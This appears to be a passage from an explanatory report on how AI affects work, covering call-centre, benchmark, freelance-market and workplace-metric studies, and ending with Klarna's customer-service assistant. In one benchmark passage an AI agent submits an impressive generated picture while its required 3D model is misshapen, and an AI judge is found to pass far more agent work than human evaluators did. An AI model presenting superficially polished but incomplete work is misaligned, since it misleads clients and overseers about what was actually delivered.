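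Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on about three million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom roughly 1,600 got the tool, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Because agents got it at different times, the researchers could compare those who had just received it with those still waiting. The company chose the order, except in a small randomised pilot, so the comparison is valid only if the early recipients were not already improving faster than the rest.

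With the tool, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled and experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

One would expect this pattern if the tool was passing the best agents' methods on to everyone else. Two other findings support this explanation. After the tool arrived, the weaker agents' messages became more like those of the stronger agents. When technical faults took the tool offline, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they got it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions as well as copying them.

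No manager had written a guide to what the best agents did, and the agents might not have been able to write one. An agent may, for example, habitually ask which device a customer is using before asking about the password, without ever having decided to. The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary work records can capture skill that nobody has put into words. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which a single agent seldom meets but thousands of agents together meet often enough for a model to learn from.

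It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the best agents' chats. A GPT-3 model could already write polite, fluent English, and finding the right technical document quickly would help any beginner. The study compared agents who had the tool with agents who didn't, so it cannot separate these causes. Giving some agents a version of the tool trained only on average agents' chats would have helped. The main results are also based on what the company recorded, such as issues resolved and customers' ratings, so an agent who stopped warning the engineers about bugs could have looked more productive in this study too.

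The tool helped the company's agents, but a person still answered every customer. It also narrowed the recorded gap between newcomers and veterans. An employer who looked only at issues resolved per hour would see less reason to pay veterans more, even though the newcomers had improved partly by using what the veterans knew.

### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues, whose theory of verification costs came up earlier, call this problem the *codifier's curse*. Experts who correct or approve a machine's work create the data that will later let a machine do without them. In their model, the knowledge available to machines grows at the rate

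δ × K × R + β × T.

K is all existing knowledge, both public and private to the company, R is the time people spend on research, and T is the time experts spend steering and checking machines. The constant δ is the productivity of research, and β is the share of the experts' work that digital systems capture. The first part is ordinary innovation. The second grows even when nobody is trying to invent anything, because corrections accumulate as experts work. If a company that used to save one correction in ten starts saving all of them, β rises tenfold, even though the experts are doing the same work.

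The formula probably overstates how fast this happens. It gives an expert's thousandth correction of the same mistake as much weight as the first, though a machine would learn little from the repetition. New problems also keep arising. If an insurer's software learns to recognise a crooked garage, the people who run the garage can open another under a different name, and the insurer will again need a person to spot it.

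Catalini and colleagues compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. For example, an employer might offer $5,000 each to ten claims handlers, who know much the same things, to write down how they judge claims. Suppose each set of notes improves the software enough to reduce every handler's future earnings by $2,000. A handler who accepts is then $3,000 better off than if they had refused, whatever the others do. But if all ten accept, each gains $5,000 and loses $20,000. The company pays $50,000 for the notes and saves $200,000 in wages.

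The handlers could avoid this by bargaining together. According to a summary by Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard, an economic study finds that collective bargaining can produce a fairer split while still allowing companies to use the knowledge. Suppose the software also brings in $100,000 of new business, making it worth $300,000 to the company. If the handlers jointly sell their notes for $25,000 each, every handler ends up $5,000 ahead and the company ends up $50,000 ahead. The workers the researchers surveyed preferred to own and sell their data individually, the arrangement that harms the handlers in this example.

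So far the curse is mostly a prediction. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) gave the same warning in *The Paradox of Professional Input* a year before Catalini and colleagues, but theirs is a perspective paper and the later work is a model. The call-centre study supports one part of the argument, since the best agents' methods helped train a tool that did little for those agents. It doesn't show that they lost pay or jobs as a result.

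Workers can also benefit from writing down what they know. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a paper about software developers, argues that doing so may sharpen their judgement and that notes written for an AI agent can also teach the next developer. It also points out that nobody has settled who owns such notes.

Keeping quiet is also risky for the worker. A handler who never mentions how to spot a dishonest garage may find that a colleague has already explained it to the software's developers, or that the company thinks the handler only copies amounts into a form.

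## If a machine's work matches a person's, can it replace the person?

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and experts in many professions often prefer a machine's report or spreadsheet to one by an experienced colleague. In these cases the machine's output matches a person's, but whether the machine can replace the person depends on who decided that the work was needed, who found the information for it, and who would have to answer for a mistake.

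### Comparing finished documents

Exposure scores only estimate which tasks AI could do. Researchers can also give AI the tasks and judge the results, as OpenAI did in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this kind. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. This gave them 44 occupations, including film editors, compliance officers and estate agents.

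People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some files to work from, and the output that the expert produced. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks. The model produces its own output from the request and the files. Another expert from the same occupation ranks the machine's and the person's outputs without knowing which is which. Each comparison typically takes over an hour. The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the machine's output, but the best-known figures also count ties. A model that wins 40% of comparisons and ties 10% therefore scores 50%, even though the person won more often.

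A win also shows only which of two outputs the expert preferred, and both might be excellent or both unusable. Experts who judged the same pair agreed 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which output came from a machine, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

In the first results, from autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 Thinking had reached 70.9% (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*) and GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74.1%, according to the news site aigazine. OpenAI has released several stronger models since. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, the company advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". A current model would probably score higher than GPT-5.2 Pro.

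Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what the work costs once somebody checks it. An expert's own output cost $361 on average. GPT-5 could produce one for less than a dollar, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review it, at a cost of $86. Suppose the expert accepts GPT-5's output 39% of the time, which was its win rate, and otherwise does the task from scratch. The expected cost is then

$1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307,

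a saving of about 15%. If checking costs the same, a model that succeeds 74% of the time brings the cost down to about $180. Below a success rate of about 24%, the company would do better not to use the model at all.

This calculation understates the machine's value in one way, because it treats every losing output as worthless. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often judged them acceptable but not as good as the person's. They rated about 29% of these outputs unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is roughly 18 unusable outputs in every hundred tasks, about two of them catastrophic. The calculation also leaves out the damage a catastrophic mistake would do if the reviewer missed it. Nobody rated the people's outputs in the same way, so it's unclear whether an experienced professional would make such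 mistakes less often.

### Judging whole commissions

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set AI agents a harder test in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for short contracts. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, and another wanted an animated advert for a tree-care company. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

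The agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver everything the client asked for. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think that its work fulfils the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects it passes is its *automation rate*.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update first published in July 2026, gives pass rates of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies have since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best agents would probably pass more of the projects now.

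GPT-5.2 passed only 2.5% of these projects, although a version of it won or tied 70.9% of the comparisons in GDPval. The kind of work probably explains much of the gap. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound, while GDPval has more of the documents and spreadsheets that language models are good at. Project length doesn't seem to be the reason, because agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The clients' briefs weren't too vague either, since the freelancers had supplied whatever information the work required.

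Experts in GDPval also judge work by a different standard from a client's. They can prefer a flawed report if the other one is worse, but a client who orders a one-minute advert won't accept one that stops after eight seconds, however good it is. In the 2025 tests, evaluators found that 36% of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted or unusable files.

Whether a machine's output matches a person's can also depend on how closely someone checks it. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture that it had made with an image generator, which would have impressed anyone who looked only at the picture, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

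The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge gave the right average for older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. A company that uses AI to check whether AI can do a job may therefore greatly overestimate what AI can do. But the human evaluators also worked quickly, averaging 11.4 minutes in the original tests, and a builder working from the floor plan might find mistakes they missed.

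### What somebody else has already done

In both tests, a person decides what needs doing and collects the information before the machine starts. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to other people, on a company's own software or on a lot of tacit knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve working with the client or in a team, and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Nobody in either test bears the consequences of a mistake, whereas a freelancer who delivers a bad floor plan may have to redo it without pay or lose the client.

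Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of this help by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length. The shorter requests left out details such as where in the files to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on them, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

More recent models still have trouble with this. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff at the research group Epoch AI gave models some of their regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find context and use the group's tools, as an employee would. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. When Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one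 small organisation, and people grading a machine on their own jobs have a reason to be strict, though they also know better than an outsider what those jobs require.

In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, an agent answered a client's question but left out a deadline she might need to know. The client, Anna, had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly told her that on either date she would meet the residence condition for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the condition at the end of August 2027, which could matter a great deal if the sale fell through. A grader who checked only whether the agent had answered Anna's question would have given it full marks.

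Machines can do long, difficult work when someone sets the task clearly. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, agents use ordinary office software to do the equivalent of several hours' work on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The best agent, Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%.

### Deciding what to do and doing it

A programmer who fixes a bug has to work out what is causing it and then change the code. *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2025) divides every skill into a decision-level part (working out what to do) and an action-level part (doing it). In the paper's example, a company wants a programmer to fix 20 bugs a week. A programmer who fixes 18 scores 90%, but the score doesn't show whether the other two fixes failed because of a wrong diagnosis or a badly made repair.

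In their model, a worker has an error rate for each part of each skill, and so does a machine. The two rates combine into an error rate for the skill, for example by averaging. The skills then combine into tasks and the tasks into a job. The job succeeds if its total error rate, Err, is no higher than a threshold τ, so the chance of success is

P = Pr(Err ≤ τ).

A programmer and a machine can have opposite strengths and still reach the same total. The figures here are invented.

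| | Error in deciding | Error in doing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Machine | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Programmer decides, machine does | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The programmer and the machine are equally good when judged by finished repairs. If a manager diagnoses each bug before handing it over, only repair errors remain, and the machine makes a third as many of those as the programmer. The machine now does better only because the manager has taken over diagnosis, which the programmer did better than the machine. If the company dismisses the programmer, the manager will have to keep diagnosing the bugs. On these figures, the company would do best to have the programmer diagnose and the machine repair, which halves the errors.

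The threshold also means that small improvements can have large effects. Suppose a client accepts a project if its total error is at most 20%, and a machine's error varies evenly by up to two percentage points either side of its average. With an average error of 23%, the machine always fails. It passes a quarter of the time at 21%, three-quarters of the time at 19%, and always at 17%. Real projects differ in difficulty, so a model's overall pass rate should rise more gradually than this. But a machine with a pass rate of 15.8% might be only slightly short of the standard on many of the other 84% of projects.

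People may not always be the ones who decide. Celis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI tools often struggle with planning and understanding context, but an agent that completes a day's worth of programming has to make many decisions along the way, including diagnosing problems. Deciding is also hard to separate from doing, since programmers often discover what is causing a bug by trying a repair. An employer would have to look at the particular job to find out which decisions the worker makes and whether a machine could make them.

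### Where the buyer sees little but the output

In online freelance markets, a machine that matches a worker's output should come closest to being able to replace the worker. Someone who orders a product description from a stranger doesn't expect the writer to train new recruits or notice a suspicious invoice, so the client would lose little unrecorded work by switching to a machine. The client can also stop placing orders without having to dismiss anyone.

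Many studies of these markets use a *difference-in-differences* design, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*. Researchers compare changes in work that AI can do with changes in work that it can't. Suppose advertised writing jobs fall from 100 a day to 75 after a chatbot comes out, while advertised manual jobs fall from 100 to 95. Writing jobs have fallen by about 21% relative to manual jobs. The comparison removes the effect of a slump that hits both kinds of work equally, but not the effect of one that mainly hits writers, such as a cut in companies' marketing budgets.

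*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Demirci and co-authors, which found that job posts for writing and coding that AI could easily do fell by 21% relative to posts for more manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. An earlier study by Hui and co-authors followed individual freelancers and found a smaller effect on earnings. Monthly earnings in the occupations most exposed to ChatGPT fell by 5.2% relative to those of other freelancers.

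A longer study, by Siddiq and Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined about 2.3 million Upwork contracts by 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. The researchers also found that, in these categories, freelancers' profiles, which include education, past jobs and clients' ratings, became about 7.8% less useful for predicting demand for them, while their hourly rates became more useful.

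So clients in these categories seem to care a little more about price and a little less about who does the work, though they still consider experience. This makes sense if a machine can bring a mediocre freelancer's work up to a good standard, or if clients now use freelancers mainly to tidy up what a machine has produced.

Accounts differ somewhat on whether the best freelancers lost the most. Hui says in INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* that "high-quality freelancers" are "losing out more than anyone else". *From Producing to Validating* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the same evidence shows top-rated freelancers did no better than others but only suggests that they did worse. Either finding would suggest that a good reputation does not protect freelancers.

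### Which freelance work fell and which rose

Demand has fallen most for short, simple jobs. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a 2025 study by Teutloff and co-authors, which found large falls in demand for writing and translation, with the steepest falls in short contracts. The study also found that in work that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming, demand rose for skilled people but fell for beginners.

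More recent counts also show declines. The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer posts in 11 of 12 main categories, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. Posts for writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27% and translation by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and projects of all kinds by 19.1%, so entry-level projects fell by about 13% relative to the market as a whole. These counts have no comparison group, but Upwork's managers told investors that AI was reducing activity on contracts worth $500 or less.

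Work that involves AI has grown, but it pays less well than it first appears to. The same article reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while the average contract brought in 13% less. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) cites Upwork data showing that freelancers in AI earned over 40% more an hour than others. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presented a joint study with Upwork, whose figures appear in MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). Fixed-price projects that mentioned AI had budgets about 52% higher than projects of the same type in the same month, but the hourly rates that clients offered were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts involving AI also took about 41% more hours. Most of the 40% premium may therefore exist because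 AI work is common in fields that already paid well.

Even in a market so favourable to replacement, the studies with comparison groups find declines of between about 5% and 21%. That is a serious loss for people who live on this income, but far from a collapse. The declines are not larger partly because agents still fail most whole projects, and partly because clients have to do more themselves without a freelancer. Somebody who used to pay $100 for a product description now has to decide what to ask the chatbot for, judge whether the answer is any good and correct it. A client who can do this in ten minutes won't hire the freelancer for that job again, but one who needs three hours may go back to paying the $100.

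### Employees who work from a brief

These results don't transfer directly to employees, who usually do more for an employer than a freelancer does for a client. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several studies that found little effect of AI on overall employment. In one of them, Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that AI use is not the main reason for falling employment among young workers in Denmark.

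However, some employees' jobs are becoming more like freelance work. A support agent who only uses templates to answer tickets that software has already sorted is working from a brief, as a freelancer does. The employer has little reason to pay such an agent extra for experience, and a machine that can match the agent's replies may well be able to take over the job.

The employer should first check that the agent isn't quietly redirecting tickets that the software sorted wrongly. The employer should also count the time spent writing the brief. If a manager has to spend ten hours a week preparing work for the machine, the manager's pay for those hours is part of the machine's cost.

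## What do documents and activity counts reveal about workers who use AI?

When an employer compares an employee's report with a machine's, the employee may also have used a machine. The report is just as useful either way, but managers can learn less about the employee from it if a machine helped. Managers read documents partly to judge the people who wrote them, since someone who writes a careful report will probably handle a crisis carefully too. AI weakens that kind of inference, whether it is drawn from documents or from counts of activity.

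### Why a good letter used to mean something

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how people can signal a quality that employers can't see. A signal works if people who have the quality can send it more easily than people who don't. Suppose an able programmer can write a letter tailored to a particular job in 10 minutes, because they quickly see what the job involves, while a weaker programmer needs 40. If each would spend up to 20 minutes to improve their chance of getting the job, only the able programmer will write the letter. Once a chatbot can write it in a minute, both will send one.

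Real signals are less tidy. Suppose half of all applicants are able, and that 80% of the able ones and 20% of the others send a good letter. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who sends a good letter is able is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If chatbots raise the shares who send a good letter to 95% and 90%, the chance becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 51%.

Without reading any letters, the employer would have put an applicant's chance of being able at 50%. A bad letter still lowers that estimate, now to one in three, but only 7.5% of applicants send one.

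### Cover letters for programming jobs

Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) tested this with 2.7 million applications for small programming jobs on Freelancer.com. They used a language model to score application letters out of 18, mainly for how closely each one addressed the job. For most applicants, they also had the time between opening the advert and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

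In that period, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as asking for $26 less. Clients had good reason to value better letters, because applicants who spent longer wrote better ones and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the website gave paying members a button that writes the application letter for them. Letters written this way scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. By spring 2024, a letter one standard deviation better was worth only about $15 to an applicant, and better letters no longer predicted five-star work. Time spent on the application still predicted it almost as well as before, but clients couldn't see how long an applicant had spent.

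Galdin and Silbert also estimate who would get hired if letters carried no information. Clients would hire the most able fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able programmers tend to charge more, so they lose work when clients have to choose mainly on price. Clients would be no worse off, because they would pay less for the weaker work.

These hiring figures come from a simulation of the market before ChatGPT, so they don't describe what has happened since. The simulation assumes that letters become useless and that clients find nothing to replace them, but real clients could give applicants a short test. It also infers workers' ability from the effort they put into applying and the rates they charge. The decline in letters' predictive power is direct evidence and is more convincing.

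### Polished papers

Scientific papers show something similar. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million papers that researchers had posted online between 2018 and June 2024, using software to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. After their first such paper, researchers posted between 36% and 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar researchers who showed no sign of using AI. The software has more chances to detect AI use by someone who writes more papers, so AI may not have caused all of this increase.

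Among papers with no sign of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference, but among papers with signs of AI, they were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The AI-assisted papers would therefore have misled an editor who took complex prose as a sign of good research.

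The software probably misses authors who heavily rewrite AI text. The papers it flags may therefore come disproportionately from less careful authors, which could explain some of the reversal.

Losing this signal also has a benefit, because polished English was always an unfair test of scientists who grew up speaking another language. The estimated increase in output was largest, at up to 89%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may turn to the author's reputation and university instead, which could disadvantage many of the same people.

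### What workers let AI hide

Neither study asked people what they were trying to conceal. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews in which Anthropic's AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. The paper examines *effort opacity*, meaning that finished work no longer shows how much effort a person put into it.

One study distinguished signs of authorship, such as a personal style or the ability to defend the content, from signs of the effort, attention or uncertainty behind the work. People resisted letting AI obscure their style or authorship in 344 cases and allowed it in 464. For effort, attention and uncertainty, they resisted in 50 cases and allowed it in 822. Workers were therefore much more protective of their authorship than of their labour, although they usually let AI obscure both.

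One software developer finished a task in 16 minutes, let the employer think it had taken all day, and took a long weekend. Another worker edited AI-written reports to sound more natural and sometimes considered adding a grammatical mistake. Van Nuenen and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what others can check. A colleague may notice an unfamiliar writing style, and some software is marketed as able to detect AI text, but nothing can detect that the developer didn't work all day.

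These are people's own accounts, given to a chatbot in 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody checked them against what happened at work. A language model did most of the classifying, and it counted activities that might hide something as well as explicit admissions. Workers clearly described the concealment in only 11% of the cases involving uncertainty. In many of the others, the worker may simply have asked a chatbot a question. The 822 cases are better evidence of how workers can use AI to hide effort than of how many intend to.

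### Twice as many changes, a third more releases

A manager who distrusts documents might prefer to count what people do. Programmers are the easiest to count, because their tools record every change.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program, and colleagues usually review them before accepting them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company. Their average rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Developers' own use of AI accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase. The rest came from a rise that affected all developers at once, which may or may not have been due to AI.

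The developers don't seem to have gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests they didn't split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts code. They found that successive AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases of finished software by 30%. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without these agents, commits rose by 140%, which is probably the fairer figure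 to compare with the rise in releases.

Both results can be true because they concern different stages of the work. AI can write a change in minutes, but people still have to decide what to build, and then test and publish it. Suppose a developer used to make 200 commits and ten releases a year. With 140% more commits and 30% more releases, that becomes 480 commits and 13 releases, or about 37 commits per release instead of 20. The new releases might be much better, or they might contain features that nobody wanted. The rate of reversals doesn't show which, since nobody has much reason to remove a useless feature that works.

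Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app stores they examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase. The app store data doesn't cover software that companies write for business customers, the kind the developers in the other study were making.

A low rate of reversals is also less reassuring when fewer people are looking for faults. At the company, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking. In public AI projects, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people also reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, typically by 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after an adjustment for who had contributed the changes, so a few prolific contributors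 may explain it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Google's DORA research programme in which organisations that used more AI delivered software faster but less stably, though this correlation doesn't show that AI was the cause.

The heaviest AI users at the company made about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users showed no increase. This may be partly because productive people choose to use AI more. Either way, a manager who ranks developers by pull requests, which used to reflect mainly skill and diligence, is now also ranking them by how much they use AI.

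### Rating people by how much AI they use

Some companies have started counting how much their employees use AI, usually in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process. In early 2026 an employee at Meta built a leaderboard of colleagues' token use, with titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that the top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost the company more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it, but Meta had already told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation for 2026.

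Gergely's *The Pulse* describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon staff gave an internal AI tool trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard. Amazon said the figures would not affect performance evaluations, but several employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching the figures, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon later withdrew the leaderboard. In October it told engineers in published guidelines that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*).

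A company that has paid for a new tool has good reason to check whether anyone uses it, and a low token count might help it find people who need training. But tokens are a cost, so ranking people by them is like ranking sales staff by travel expenses, which may track sales for a while but will stop tracking them once staff know about the ranking.

Judging workers by token counts can also be unfair. Someone who takes four months of parental leave will use about a third fewer tokens in a year than a colleague who uses AI at the same rate. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees who had taken protected leave sued the company, alleging that it chose whom to lay off partly by using token dashboards and activity data. Meta denies this and says people made the decisions (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*). A company that uses such counts could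 at least divide them by the months each person worked.

Monitoring AI use can also reduce it, if workers think that using AI looks like a weakness. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator would help decide who got more work at double the pay. When the evaluator could see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's, they did so 26.2% of the time, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator could not. Their accuracy also fell, from 79.1% to 76.4%, although they had been told that only accuracy would count. When some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. A record of AI use may therefore reflect mainly what workers think their boss wants to see.

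### Documents that make work for colleagues

When someone uses AI to produce a document quickly, other people may have to spend time making sense of it. Suppose an employee uses AI to write a project update and saves 50 minutes, but the update is so vague that five colleagues each spend 15 minutes working out what it means. The team has lost 25 minutes overall, even though the employee looks more productive in the records.

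A project lead interviewed by Van Nuenen and colleagues said that an AI note-taker left out tasks people had agreed to do and invented others, while some coworkers skipped the call because they expected to read the notes. The developers' reviewers had a similar problem, as each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

It is hard to say how common this is, partly because many of the figures come from companies with something to sell. Barry's *AI Is Turning Work Into a Performance Metric* cites a study by Smallpdf, which sells document software, that found people abandon 16% of professional documents before finishing, sharing or using them. People abandoned documents long before chatbots, so this isn't evidence about AI, and abandoned documents don't waste colleagues' time. Barry also cites a survey of 2,000 workers by Cornerstone OnDemand, which sells training software. It found that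 17% sometimes pretended to use AI, by their own account.

### Why everyone starts to look replaceable

If everyone's documents are equally good, a manager who relies on them will see little difference between employees, or between them and the machine. Sometimes the manager is right, since AI suggestions made the weaker agents in the call-centre study better at their jobs. But employees who produce similar documents can also differ greatly.

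Suppose AI drafts 2,000 risk reports a year for a bank, and one in ten contains an error that would cost $1,000. Two analysts, each paid $60,000, check 1,000 reports each. One catches 90 of the 100 errors in those reports, saving the bank $90,000. The other catches 10, saving $10,000. The bank should keep the first analyst and could replace the second by using the AI's reports unchecked.

The two analysts' reports look much the same. Even a manager who could recognise every error would have about a 39% chance of finding none in ten of the careless analyst's reports. If the manager knows only that the two analysts together prevent $100,000 of losses, each seems to be worth $50,000, which is less than each is paid. The bank dismisses both and gains $20,000 a year. It would have gained $50,000 by dismissing only the careless one, but it may never discover this because dismissing both was also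 profitable.

The owner of a small handyman business, interviewed for the study of effort opacity, realised that a graphic designer the business used was working with AI. The owner began writing the designer's instructions as if for a chatbot, and concluded that the business "really ought to just skip the middleman". The owner may have been right, if the designer was only copying and pasting. But a designer who tried ten images and rejected nine bad ones would have sent the same kind of file.

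### Asking, watching and waiting

The bank's manager could ask the analysts to explain their reports. Someone who has checked a report should be able to say which figures looked doubtful and what would change the conclusion. If ten analysts each write a report a week and each explanation takes 15 minutes, the manager would spend two and a half hours a week on this, and the analysts would spend the same amount of time in total. Asking about one report in five, chosen at random, would cut the manager's time to half an hour and still give every analyst a reason to understand what they submit.

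Oral questioning favours confident, fluent speakers, so it could bring back the disadvantage that AI has reduced for people working in a second language. People can also rehearse their answers. A medical student in the interviews checked diagnoses with an AI tool before presenting them to a senior doctor. This may have helped the patients, but the senior doctor saw less of what the student didn't know.

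Watching people work shows more, but the image-categorising experiment suggests being watched can make them work worse. A short paid test has fewer drawbacks, especially if applicants can use whatever tools they would use in the job. The employer could put a few errors into an AI draft and see who finds them. At the bank, a test with 20 planted errors would almost certainly distinguish the two analysts, since one would find about 18 and the other about 2. But the test takes time to prepare, and people may look harder for errors when they know someone has planted them.

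Freelancer.com could also show clients how long each applicant spent on an application, since this still predicted good work after cover letters no longer did. The time spent probably wouldn't remain a good predictor for long, because applicants could leave the page open without working on the application.

Measuring results avoids much of this, because a customer who keeps using an app doesn't care who or what wrote it. But results take time and depend on luck. A developer who releases four products one year and six the next may not have improved. Barry quotes Louis Beaumont, the founder of a software company, on why few businesses measure results properly: "Output is a screenshot. Outcome is a study." Results are more reliable for a team over a year or two, because some of the luck averages out, but they don't show which members the company could do without.

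## What happened when employers replaced staff with AI?

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Ford are among the best-known companies said to have tried to replace staff with AI and then changed their minds, but their cases differ. Klarna still uses AI for most of its customer chats, Commonwealth Bank called off its cuts within weeks, and Ford may never have replaced anyone with AI.

### Klarna's customer-service assistant

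Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built on OpenAI's technology had been answering its customers for a month. Klarna judged the assistant by the usual call-centre measures. Klarna (2024) reported that it had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

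The figure of 700 refers to the amount of work done, not the number of people dismissed. Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant had also changed how Klarna hired, to the disadvantage of everyone except engineers. According to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna laid off support staff who knew the company well.

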